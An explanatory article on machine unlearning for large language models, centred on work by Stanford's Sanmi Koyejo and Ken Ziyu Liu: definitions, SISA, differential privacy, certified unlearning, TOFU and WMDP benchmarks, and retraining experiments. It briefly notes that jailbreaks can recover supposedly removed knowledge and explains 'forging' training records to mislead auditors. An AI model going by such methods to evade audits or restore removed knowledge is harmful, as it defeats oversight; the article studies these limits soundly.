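# Stanford Trustworthy AI Research on machine unlearning for large language models

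## Machine unlearning and the Stanford researchers who wrote about it

Machine unlearning means changing or rebuilding a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Researchers took up the problem in the mid-2010s because of European privacy law. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text that include personal details, copyrighted books and news articles, and information that could help someone carry out an attack. People may later want any of this removed from the model.

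Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Ken Ziyu Liu, one of his doctoral students, wrote or co-wrote five works on machine unlearning in 2024 and 2025: a survey of the field, an essay, a retraining experiment, a paper on provable guarantees and a paper written with lawyers.

### Deleting a record and deleting its influence

Suppose an AI company trained a language model on a newspaper article, and the publisher wants the article removed. If the company had only stored the article in a database, an engineer could easily delete that record without changing the others. Google did more or less this when Europeans asked it to take down links. Ken Ziyu Liu (2024) explains in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that deletion is practical when a company keeps its data in a structured form such as a search index.

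A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and has no record of the article to look up. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The article takes part in a few of those adjustments. Each one shifts many parameters slightly, and every later adjustment builds on the previous one. By the end, the article's contribution is spread through the parameters and mixed with those of all the other documents, and nobody knows how to subtract it cleanly. The company can still delete the file from its disks, but Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that this does not help if the information remains in the trained model. Liu compares training data to a consumable, which nobody can return after using it.

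Copies make the problem worse, because other websites quote the article, summarize it and argue with it. Liu gives the example of the New York Times, which could ask a company to unlearn its articles but could not list every quotation and reworking of them. Somebody therefore has to decide the unlearning scope, the range of questions and facts that a request to forget should cover. A request simply to remove the article leaves open whether the publisher wants only its own wording gone or also the news that the article broke, which by now appears in fifty other newspapers.

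### What counts as having unlearned something

The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, in this case the article and any copies the company can find. The retain set contains examples on which the model should keep performing well, such as the rest of the training text. Koloskova and colleagues write $D$ for the whole training set, $D_f$ for the forget set and $A$ for the training procedure. The company now has the model $A(D)$. The publisher would like it to have $A(D \setminus D_f)$, the model that the same procedure would have produced without the forget set.

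In their survey, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Sijia Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the terms more loosely. Their forget set need not come from the training data, because a developer can also write synthetic examples that represent what the model should forget. This makes little difference when the target is a single article, but a great deal when it is knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, because then any forget set is only a sample of what the model should lose.

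The retraining baseline, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning, is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining removes the influence of the publisher's article, but not necessarily knowledge of the events it reported. If other newspapers covered the same events, the retrained model would probably still describe them correctly, and it might answer every question the publisher thought to ask. Liu raises this objection to tests that expect a model to do badly on forgotten examples, because a forgotten example may closely resemble, or even duplicate, something in the retain set.

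Retraining is also expensive. The company has to repeat a training run that may have cost it a great deal of money, and it needs the entire original training set. Sijia Liu and colleagues note that each request would need its own retraining, so if a second publisher writes in the following week, the company has to start again. Before retraining, an engineer also has to find the text to remove, and Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter among a trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

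Exact unlearning is any procedure that produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set. It refers to a distribution because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data usually end with different parameters. Retraining meets this standard by definition, but a scheme called SISA takes less computation. The developer splits the training set into $N$ parts that do not overlap, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove the publisher's article, the company retrains only the model whose part contains it, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the computation of full retraining. No further proof is necessary, because the other models were never trained on the article. (Liu adds in a footnote that a long run of requests can leave the parts lopsided in a way that fresh training would not, so the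 match is not quite perfect.) However, each small model learns from a fraction of the data, while the success of large language models has come from training one big model on as much data as possible. A company that did not split its data at the start would have to train again to use SISA.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, aiming to imitate the retraining baseline with far less computation. For the article, the company might run extra training steps that make the model less likely to produce the article's text, mixed with ordinary steps on the retain set so that the model does not get worse elsewhere. The company can then show that the model no longer recites the article when asked, but it usually cannot prove that nothing of the article is left.

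Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a mathematical bound on how far the result can differ from a retrained model. In the definition that Koloskova and colleagues use, let $U$ be the model after unlearning and $R$ the output of some procedure that never had access to the forget set. For every possible outcome $O$,

$$\Pr[U = O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R = O] + \delta,$$

and the same has to hold with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two are statistically indistinguishable, and retraining achieves exactly that. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome may be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The definition does not fix how small the two numbers ought to be. Liu asks who is supposed to decide that, and it is a fair question to put to anyone who offers a publisher a certificate.

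Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called unlearning. A developer can remove an article's influence from a model, or can merely suppress it by making certain outputs less likely while the influence remains. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by which of these they aim to do. *Position* (2026), a position paper from Yonsei University, proposes to reserve the word "unlearning" for results that are indistinguishable from a retrained model. Its example is a model that has learned an ability from certain training examples. Suppressing those examples in the output leaves the model able to solve new problems of the same kind, while retraining without them removes the ability. Under this proposal, many current methods would no longer be called unlearning. Liu's essay is more permissive and accepts a model that at least "behaves like" the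 retrained one. The looser usage will probably persist, so a publisher who hears that a company has "unlearned" an article should ask whether the company removed the article's influence or only suppressed it.

### From privacy to copyright and dangerous knowledge

The original motive for machine unlearning was the "right to be forgotten", the common name for Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Article 17 lets people ask a service provider to delete their data. Koloskova and colleagues trace the idea of unlearning to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and Liu credits the European rule with driving the early research. He also thinks the rule's drafters had accounts and search results in mind, not machine learning, and could hardly have foreseen how difficult it would be to separate one person's data from everything else in a neural network.

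Early work on unlearning dealt with small networks trained on data such as photographs of faces. Language models were also trained on paywalled journalism, novels, abusive material and laboratory know-how, which gave new groups of people reasons to want something removed. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. Safety researchers began to ask whether a developer could remove knowledge useful for building weapons from a model. By October 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) listed personal data, copyrighted material and knowledge open to misuse as the usual reasons for unlearning.

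Liu sorts these motives into two categories with different requirements. The first, access revocation, covers private and copyrighted data. It treats the data as borrowed, perhaps without permission, so the owner should be able to take it back. The publisher's request falls into this category. The owner may want proof that the developer has complied, which is not always possible. Liu suspects that payment would often serve better. He compares the owner to Alice, who would rather Bob paid for the cheesecake of hers that he ate than brought it back up, though he admits the comparison is imperfect because Bob may already have digested it. Where payment will not do, he suggests that companies collect deletion requests and satisfy them all at the next scheduled retraining, which many carry out anyway to keep their models current. Lawmakers could set the deadlines. The publisher would then wait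 some months for a model retrained without its data.

The second category is model correction, in which a developer wants to repair a model that was trained on something undesirable, such as toxic language, bias, stale facts or dangerous knowledge. Suppose the publisher has no complaint, but the company discovers that the article explains how to make napalm. Removing the article's influence won't be enough if a dozen other pages carry the same recipe. The company wants the model to lose an ability, whatever its source, so it needs a different forget set and a different test of success. One such test is WMDP, a set of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, which developers can give a model before and after unlearning.

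Liu argues that one can be more lenient about correction because it is usually a developer's choice rather than a legal requirement, and because people readily deploy systems they judge "sufficiently safe" without formal guarantees. This is a reasonable account of current practice, but it oddly requires stronger proof that a model has forgotten a news article than that it has forgotten information about a weapon. Liu grants that failures of correction can do real harm. The leniency is easier to defend if unlearning is only one safeguard among several, which is how he thinks developers should treat it for safety purposes.

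### Koyejo, Liu and the five works

Koyejo is an assistant professor of computer science and leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, or STAIR. On his Stanford page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, he describes the group's subject as the "measurement-theoretic foundations" of trustworthy AI. In practice, this covers the evaluation of AI systems, algorithmic accountability and privacy, with applications in healthcare and science. Koyejo and Percy Liang both advise Liu. According to Stanford Data Science's profile *Ken Ziyu Liu*, Liu studies privacy in large AI models, including what they memorize and whether one can tell what data they were trained on. He came to unlearning from privacy research. According to Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, he wrote a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on differential privacy, the theory behind the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ used in certified unlearning.

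Sijia Liu and colleagues posted the survey as a preprint on 13 February 2024 and revised it five times by December, when they marked it as accepted by *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal published it in February 2025. Sijia Liu, the first author, works at Michigan State University, and Koyejo is the thirteenth of fourteen authors. Ken Liu wrote his essay alone and posted it on his Stanford website in May 2024, thanking Koyejo and fifteen others for discussion and feedback.

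*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on unlearning as a general tool for policy. It was released in December 2024 and appeared a year later in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its 37 authors include computer scientists and legal scholars. Ken Liu is one of eight first authors, and Koyejo is a co-author.

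The other two works are technical papers from 2025, both for ICML, another of the main conferences. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, from March, Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) reported what happened when they removed texts from a training set and retrained. Ken Liu is the first author and did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind; both of his advisers are co-authors. The paper on certified unlearning, by Koloskova and colleagues with Koyejo as last author, followed in June. Ken Liu had no part in it. The Stanford Trustworthy AI Research team list includes both of its lead authors, Anastasia Koloskova as a former postdoctoral researcher and Youssef Allouah as a current one.

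Ken Liu did not write the survey either, but readers could easily think he did. Three of its authors have the surname Liu: Sijia Liu, Yang Liu and Chris Yuhao Liu. Chris Yuhao Liu, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, could be mistaken for Ken Ziyu Liu. The survey and the essay came out three months apart on the same subject, and either can be cited as "Liu 2024". Koyejo also lists the survey among his group's publications in Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *Research Topics* (2025). Readers who see "Liu" and "Koyejo" on the survey may assume that these are the student and his adviser, as they are on the retraining experiment.

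The survey's accepted manuscript marks Yuanshun Yao and Jinghan Jia as equal contributors but does not describe what each author did, so it does not show how much of the work is Koyejo's. His place near the end of the author list would fit a senior adviser, but that order is only a convention and is not evidence of what he wrote.

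## Reviews of the literature: the 2024 survey and the 2024 essay

The survey and the essay both review other people's work and report no new experiments. Such reviews can show where researchers disagree about terms and what they have left unmeasured, but not which method works best, because the studies they cover used different models, data and tests. Of the 21 entries in Sijia Liu and colleagues' table of earlier work, 11 list no measure of efficiency, one lists no test of whether the model forgot anything, and another lists no test of whether the model still worked afterwards.

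### An objective with two losses

Sijia Liu and colleagues write unlearning as a minimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. Each $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response the model should keep giving to a prompt in the retain set, and $y_f$ is the response the developer wants to a prompt in the forget set after unlearning, such as "I don't know" to a question about the publisher's article. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns the desired response a high probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the retain set. A low forget loss is good because it means the model has learned the replacement response.

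Suppose an engineer has two candidate models. Model A has a forget loss of 0.2 and a retain loss of 1.0, so it has forgotten well but become worse at everything else. Model B has losses of 0.6 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A has the better (lower) score, at $0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.70$ against $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.85$ for B. With $\lambda = 2$, B has the better score, at 1.6 against 2.2. They tie at $\lambda = 0.8$. The formula doesn't determine $\lambda$, which depends on how much harm the article does and how much damage users will tolerate. Sijia Liu and colleagues recommend looking at the whole trade-off, meaning every model for which neither loss can be reduced without increasing the other.

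The engineer also has to choose the replacement response $y_f$. Researchers who tried to remove Harry Potter from a model trained it to write "Skyball" in place of "Quidditch". Sijia Liu and colleagues object that such substitutes make it hard to distinguish unlearning from making things up. Training the model to refuse avoids this problem, but it can also make the model refuse questions it ought to answer.

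### How developers change the model

The simplest method, gradient ascent, needs no replacement response. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the loss on the forget set, so each step makes the article's text less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a simple classifier to explain why this often ruins the model. The size of each step is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Steps shrink in ordinary training as $p$ rises towards 1, but in gradient ascent $p$ falls towards 0, so the steps grow to full size and stay there even after the model has lost the example. The reversed loss has no lower limit, so training keeps changing parameters that the model's other abilities also depend on. In their tests, the model's usefulness quickly dropped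 to zero and it began to write gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization, adapts a method for training models on human preferences. It treats the forget set as responses that people rejected, with no preferred response to set against them. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The new method multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

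$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the factor. With $\beta = 1$, the factor has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely, and training almost leaves that example alone. If $\beta$ is close to zero the factor stays near 1, which is just gradient ascent again. Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower with their loss. They also got reasonable results when forgetting half of a test dataset, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

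The output can still be odd. Sijia Liu and colleagues give an example from a model that had unlearned a fictitious author in this way. When asked for the author's name, the model answered "John Smith" instead of the correct name, then added a meaningless fragment.

Other researchers first look for the layers, neurons or weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge, and then change only those. One technique, causal tracing, disturbs the model's input and then restores its internal signals piece by piece to see which layer brings the answer back. Sijia Liu and colleagues favor targeted changes because they take less computation and may do less damage elsewhere. The approach assumes that the knowledge is stored in specific parts of the model, which is more plausible for a single fact than for a newspaper's whole archive.

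All these methods alter the model itself. Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and instead add instructions to the prompt or filter the model's inputs and outputs.

### Liu's five forms

Liu sorts the field differently, by what a developer can guarantee and how precisely the request identifies the data. His five forms are exact unlearning, unlearning through differential privacy, empirical unlearning of known examples, empirical unlearning of knowledge that nobody can tie to a list of examples, and asking the model to unlearn. He uses "empirical" to mean adjusting a trained model without any guarantee.

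His main example of exact unlearning is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. SISA splits the training data into shards, each with its own model, and cuts each shard into slices. It trains each model on one slice after another and saves the parameters before each new slice. If the publisher's article is in slice 40 of 50, in shard 7 of 20, the company deletes the article, loads the parameters it saved just before that slice, and retrains on slices 40 to 50 of shard 7. All 20 models vote on the answer to each question.

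With those numbers of shards and slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. Sharding also stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards, because by then nearly every shard contains something to delete.

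Liu thinks sharding is worth reconsidering for large models, because researchers have had some success merging separately trained models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes a more limited version, in which developers keep a pretrained model fixed and use SISA only for small components they add and train later. This would help a publisher only if its article was in the later training data.

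Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one example can affect the model. The developer usually computes a separate gradient for each training example, which gives the direction and size of the change that example would make to the parameters. The developer then scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and the article's gradient has length 10, the developer divides it by 10. The developer then combines the gradients, adds random noise and updates the parameters. The scaling bounds the article's effect, and the noise hides most of what is left. The guarantee has the same form as the inequality for certified unlearning, but it compares models trained on two datasets that differ in a single example. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

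The argument for counting this as unlearning is that if nobody can tell whether the article was in the training set, there is nothing to unlearn. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it because forgetting means reducing an example's contribution to zero. Any $\varepsilon$ above zero allows each example some contribution, and the model could not learn at all without such contributions. The disagreement is over whether a small, bounded trace counts as forgotten, not over the mathematics. A publisher and a company might well answer differently.

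For large models, the practical objections probably matter more. Liu notes that separate gradients for every example take too much memory and that the noise can badly hurt accuracy. The guarantee also weakens as requests accumulate, at best in proportion to the square root of their number, so a hundred requests loosen it about tenfold at best. He considers the method much more realistic for fine-tuning data (used to train a finished model further) than for the original training set.

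### The NeurIPS 2023 challenge

In 2023, 1,121 teams entered a NeurIPS competition on empirical unlearning of known examples. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, who ran it, describe the competition in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024). The model predicted people's age group from photographs of their faces. Entrants had to make it forget roughly 2% of the training photographs in a small fraction of the time needed for retraining.

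The organizers ran each entry 512 times on the same trained model and compared the results with 512 models retrained without the forget set. For each forgotten photograph, they measured each model's confidence in the right answer. They searched for the cutoffs that best separated the two groups and used the error rates to estimate $\varepsilon$. The points for a photograph halved with every increase of 0.5 in $\varepsilon$. The final score was the average number of points, reduced if the model had become less accurate than a retrained one.

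Liu reports scores of about 0.19 for retraining, 0.12 for the winner and 0.06 for the baseline, which puts the winner clearly above the baseline and below retraining. These scores are not percentages of data forgotten. Even retraining scores low, probably because a search over many cutoffs will find some accidental difference between any two groups of 512 models. Liu describes the baseline as simple gradient ascent on the forget set, but according to Triantafillou and colleagues it was a short round of further training on the retain set. The organizers supplied the baseline, so their description is probably right.

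Liu also criticized the organizers for starting all 512 runs from one model, which might have been unusual by chance. Triantafillou and colleagues later checked this with new starting models. They found that using a single model had led the competition to underrate one leading entry, which used little randomness of its own, but the ranking was stable across the more careful versions of the test.

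### Knowledge without a list of examples

Competition entrants received an exact list of the photographs to remove. Liu's 2024 example, a request to forget that Joe Biden is the US president, comes with no such list because the fact appears in news, books and casual messages. It is also unclear whether the request covers the color of Biden's cat. Developers mostly use the same methods as before, but they first have to find or invent the examples to unlearn.

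Liu proposes a spectrum of unlearning hardness. Car accidents in Palo Alto should be easier to forget than who is president, which should be easier to forget than the fact that the sun rises every day. The more fundamental a fact is, the more other facts depend on it. A developer cannot remove a sufficiently fundamental fact without making the model contradict itself, so some unlearning requests may be impossible to satisfy.

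This is an intuition, and Liu admits he has others that conflict with it. An example from late in training might be easy to remove, since the model has learned little that depends on it, or hard, since the model has had less time to forget it. He leaves open whether anyone could distinguish what a model can unlearn from what it cannot.

### Whether prompting counts

In the fifth form of unlearning he describes, a developer instructs the model to pretend not to know who Harry Potter is. The developer can also put examples from the forget set into the prompt with deliberately wrong labels for the model to follow. Pretending works best for famous subjects. To hide an obscure person's address this way, the developer would have to write the address into the prompt, and the model might then leak it.

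Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that prompting and filtering could do about as well on unlearning tests as fine-tuning. But Sijia Liu and colleagues doubt that such methods produce "genuinely unlearned models". They compare these methods to defenses against manipulated inputs that looked secure until someone attacked them properly, and warn that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, can bring the knowledge back.

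Ken Liu is less troubled, arguing that fine-tuning usually comes without proof too and is "perhaps not fundamentally different". He cares about which approach steers the model better and which is harder to attack. In 2024 his intuition was that fine-tuning was better on both counts, though he thought better models and defenses could change that.

Sijia Liu and colleagues have the stronger argument about removal, because a prompt leaves every parameter unchanged, and anyone who obtains the model without the prompt has the original. Ken Liu has a point about behavior, because the survey itself lists jailbreaks that recover knowledge from models after fine-tuning. The result from Thaker and colleagues also raises a problem with the tests. If a model can pass a test because it was instructed to pretend, the test does not measure removal. They call for measures that distinguish the two.

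### Why forgetting is hard to measure

Developers who could retrain a model from scratch would seldom need approximate unlearning, so there is usually no retrained model to compare with. As a substitute, Sijia Liu and colleagues mention looking at how the model handles similar text that it never trained on. Ken Liu sees a deeper problem, which is that the retrained model's behavior may be undefined. He asks what a language model should think Biden is, if not a politician. It might guess, refuse or be confidently wrong. These plausible responses would get very different scores on any measure of distance from a retrained model.

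Low accuracy on the forget set is no substitute for comparison with a retrained model. In the NeurIPS experiments, the retrained models correctly classified 85.6% of the photographs in the forget set, which they had never seen. An entrant who reduced that figure to zero would have made their model less like the retrained ones.

It is often unclear how much a request covers, which adds to the difficulty. Sijia Liu and colleagues want harder tests of both what the model should forget and what it should keep. They say testers should paraphrase the forgotten material, translate it, and ask questions that reach it through several steps of reasoning. Testers should also check closely related knowledge that the model ought to keep, such as econometrics after a request to forget economics.

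Another common check is membership inference, an attack used to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to training on huge datasets for only a few passes, and to the fuzzy boundary between texts inside and outside the training set. If an attack fails to pick out the publisher's article after unlearning, that is poor evidence that the model has forgotten it, because the attack might have failed before unlearning too.

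Researchers have since improved the attacks somewhat. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, got useful results by combining evidence from many documents, which would suit a publisher with a large archive better than a person with one web page. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that needs much more computation because it requires training many comparison models. It worked, but in practical settings its chance of ranking a training text above an outside text stayed below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

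Inspecting the model's parameters doesn't prove that the publisher's article has been unlearned either. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that training on different data can produce practically the same parameters, and they called substituting one dataset for another "forging". Each training update uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples. If gradients were single numbers, a batch with the article might have gradients of 1 and 3, which average 2. A batch without the article, with gradients of 2 and 2, would produce the same update. A company could therefore present a training record that omits the article and hand over the model unchanged.

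The parameters alone therefore may not prove deletion, even after honest retraining. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only offer evidence that it carried out a particular procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check it. Sijia Liu and colleagues caution that later work found forged records can contain errors unlike those of real training, so an auditor might detect the forgery. Liu points out that an auditor who only wants the model to do badly on a specified set of inputs can test it on them.

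### TOFU and WMDP

Two benchmarks from early 2024 avoid some of these problems. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned language models on all 200 and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the researchers knew exactly where the models had learned about them. They could also cheaply make a reference model by fine-tuning only on the authors to be kept. (Liu describes the reference as the original language model. That would be a poor standard, because the original knows none of the authors and the unlearned model should still know most of them.)

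To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues compare the average probability a model assigns to several wrong answers with the probability it assigns to a reworded correct one. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.5, this "truth ratio" is 0.2, and the model has evidently retained the fact. The correct answer is reworded because a model may have lost the exact sentence but kept the information. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. A low p-value means the two are distinguishable and the unlearning has failed, while a high one means only that the test found no difference.

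The four methods tested did poorly. With two authors to forget, which gives the test only 40 questions, none reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors, some models came closer to the reference but became unusable. In one run, performance fell most on the authors the model should have kept, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. This fits Liu's view that facts are harder to remove the more they are tied to other facts, although he did not use "fundamental" to mean quite the same thing as closeness of subject.

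For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write 4,157 multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge, at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, the team asked about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the truly dangerous material. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The benchmark does not compare models with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, so a low score is evidence about what a model can answer, not about whose data still influences it.

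Liu preferred these benchmarks to example-level scores like those of the NeurIPS challenge. A language model can express the same fact in many ways, so the probability of one forgotten sentence is a poor guide to whether the model retains the fact. He also thought the measure of success should depend on the purpose of unlearning, with exact wording checked for a leaked phone number and toxicity rated for abusive language. His argument is persuasive for safety, but a publisher who wants its article's influence removed still needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on the article. TOFU offers that comparison only for invented people.

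Researchers adopted both TOFU and WMDP. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP.

### The essay in the classroom

The computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov links to the essay in *Unlearning*, his slides for a 2025 course on trustworthy AI. Like Liu, he divides the motives for unlearning into revoking access to data and correcting a model's behavior, and he explains forging with the same two examples, points on a straight line and batches with equal gradients. These similarities suggest that he drew on the essay more widely, but they do not prove it, because the link appears only on the slide about unlearning concepts.

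## Experiments and proofs: what retraining and certified methods show

Researchers seldom test unlearning by retraining a model, because retraining takes so much computation. Ken Liu and colleagues used models small enough to retrain. Training one with 1.6 billion parameters took the equivalent of about eight days on a single high-end graphics processor. They identified passages that a model could reproduce word for word, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still reproduce many of the deleted passages.

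### What retraining leaves behind

The experiments used a completion test to measure what a model could recite. The model was given the first 25 tokens of a 50-token passage and continued it by always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counted as completed only if the model's next 25 tokens matched the original exactly. Long passages hardly ever match by luck, so a completion looks like good evidence that the model trained on the passage. In the slides for his conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) notes that the New York Times offered GPT-4 completions as such evidence in its lawsuit.

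Checking this evidence requires a rule for when a text counts as part of the training data. The usual rule is n-gram membership, which counts a text if it shares a run of $n$ tokens with anything in the training set. A 50-token passage counts at $n = 50$ only if the training set contains an exact copy, but at $n = 5$ it counts if any five consecutive tokens from it appear there.

Liu and colleagues trained a base model, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on 33.6 billion tokens from educational web pages. They tested the first 50 tokens of every training document and collected the passages that the model completed. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of them. They then filtered these passages out of the training data and trained a new model on what was left. The weakest filter removed only exact copies, and the strongest removed any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with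 any of the passages.

| Text removed | Training tokens kept | Passages the new model completed | Share of 151,598 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 60,742 | 40.1% |
| Any 20-token overlap | 99.4% | 12,066 | 8.0% |
| Any 10-token overlap | 98.4% | 3,923 | 2.6% |
| Any 5-token overlap | 69% | 1,652 | 1.1% |

The weakest filter removed about 17 million tokens and the strongest about 10 billion, nearly a third of the data. With the strongest filter, the model still reproduced 1,652 passages.

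To see how much depended on chance, the team trained five models on the data without exact copies. Each completed between 60,035 and 66,077 of the deleted passages, but only 34,185, or 23%, were completed by all five. Chance therefore partly determines which passages a model completes, but has little effect on the total. Model size made little difference. New models with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters completed 40% to 48% of the passages after the weakest filter and 1.0% to 1.8% after the strongest. With passages of 100 tokens, the completion rate after the weakest filter was 43% of 88,803, or about 38,500.

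Most of the passages that survived the weak filters had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. One was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filter had deleted that exact passage but missed a page that quoted the amendment without the words "speedy and public". Another was an advertisement that an essay-selling company had posted many times, with a different essay topic each time. The passages that survived the strongest filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. One was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. The model presumably learned those facts from pages that worded them differently, so deleting one list would not remove them.

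Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, meaning a completion that went beyond nearby texts and recognizable patterns. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the counts. Searching the training data for near-duplicates was so resource-intensive that they did it for only six passages, two for each of three filters, and they found some for all six. For the rest, they read samples and used indirect measures, such as whether a model trained on different data completed the same passages.

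The 40% figure is a share of the passages that the first model had already memorized, not of everything the team might have deleted. All of these passages came from the openings of web pages, where boilerplate is common, so a paragraph from the middle of a publisher's article would probably behave differently. The models were also tiny by current standards, the passages were short, and all the text came from one collection. In a second experiment, the team showed that a model can learn to complete a passage from text that shares no n-gram with it, and that larger models generally do this better.

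The retrained models meet the usual standard for perfect unlearning because they were not trained on the deleted text. But a company could retrain without the publisher's article and still have a model that outputs the first paragraph, because another site quoted it with one word changed. Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a given text.

For near-duplicates, the company did delete too little, and a better matching rule would help, although Liu notes in his slides that comparing texts by meaning takes too much computation across trillions of tokens. A better rule would not help with the times table, because the model can complete it without having seen a copy. The result also weakens the completion test as evidence. Completion and membership usually go together, but a completion does not prove that the training set contained the text under any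 particular choice of $n$.

### A certificate for neural networks

Retraining guarantees that the forget set had no influence on the model. Koloskova and colleagues tried to get nearly the same guarantee with less computation. Their certificate has the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ form described earlier, with $\varepsilon$ set to 1 and $\delta$ to 0.00001 throughout. It compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set and then put through the same unlearning procedure. Nobody has to train this second model, because only the proof uses it.

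The procedure treats the model's parameters as one long vector $x$. The developer first scales the vector down if its length exceeds a limit $C_0$. The developer then repeats the following step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\big(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda x_t\big) + \xi_{t+1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on a batch from the retain set, and $\Pi_{C_1}$ scales it down to a length of at most $C_1$. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the step size, $\lambda$ pulls all the parameters towards zero, and $\xi$ is fresh random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on every parameter. In the experiments, fewer than 100 steps were enough for the certificate. Ordinary fine-tuning without noise then follows on the retain set. This cannot weaken the guarantee because it never uses the forget set.

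To see why this works, imagine running the procedure twice, once from the original model and once from a model trained without the publisher's article. If $C_0$ is 20, the two starting points are at most 40 apart. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $C_1$ is 10, each step can push them at most another 0.2 apart, whatever the gradients are. The developer therefore knows how much noise will hide the difference. Without the pull towards zero, the required variance over $T$ steps is

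$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\gamma T\big)^2.$$

With these settings, the noise variance is lowest at 200 steps, where each step needs about one forty-fifth of the variance needed when noise is added only once.

Earlier certified methods assumed that the loss was convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region) or at least smooth, because they needed a limit on how differently two models could respond to the same data. A neural network's loss is usually not convex and often not smooth. Koloskova and colleagues get this limit from the scaling, so their method assumes nothing about the loss and works with any original training algorithm. The developer still needs the retain set and an exact list of what to forget. The proof covers a series of requests only if the choice of what to delete doesn't depend on earlier results.

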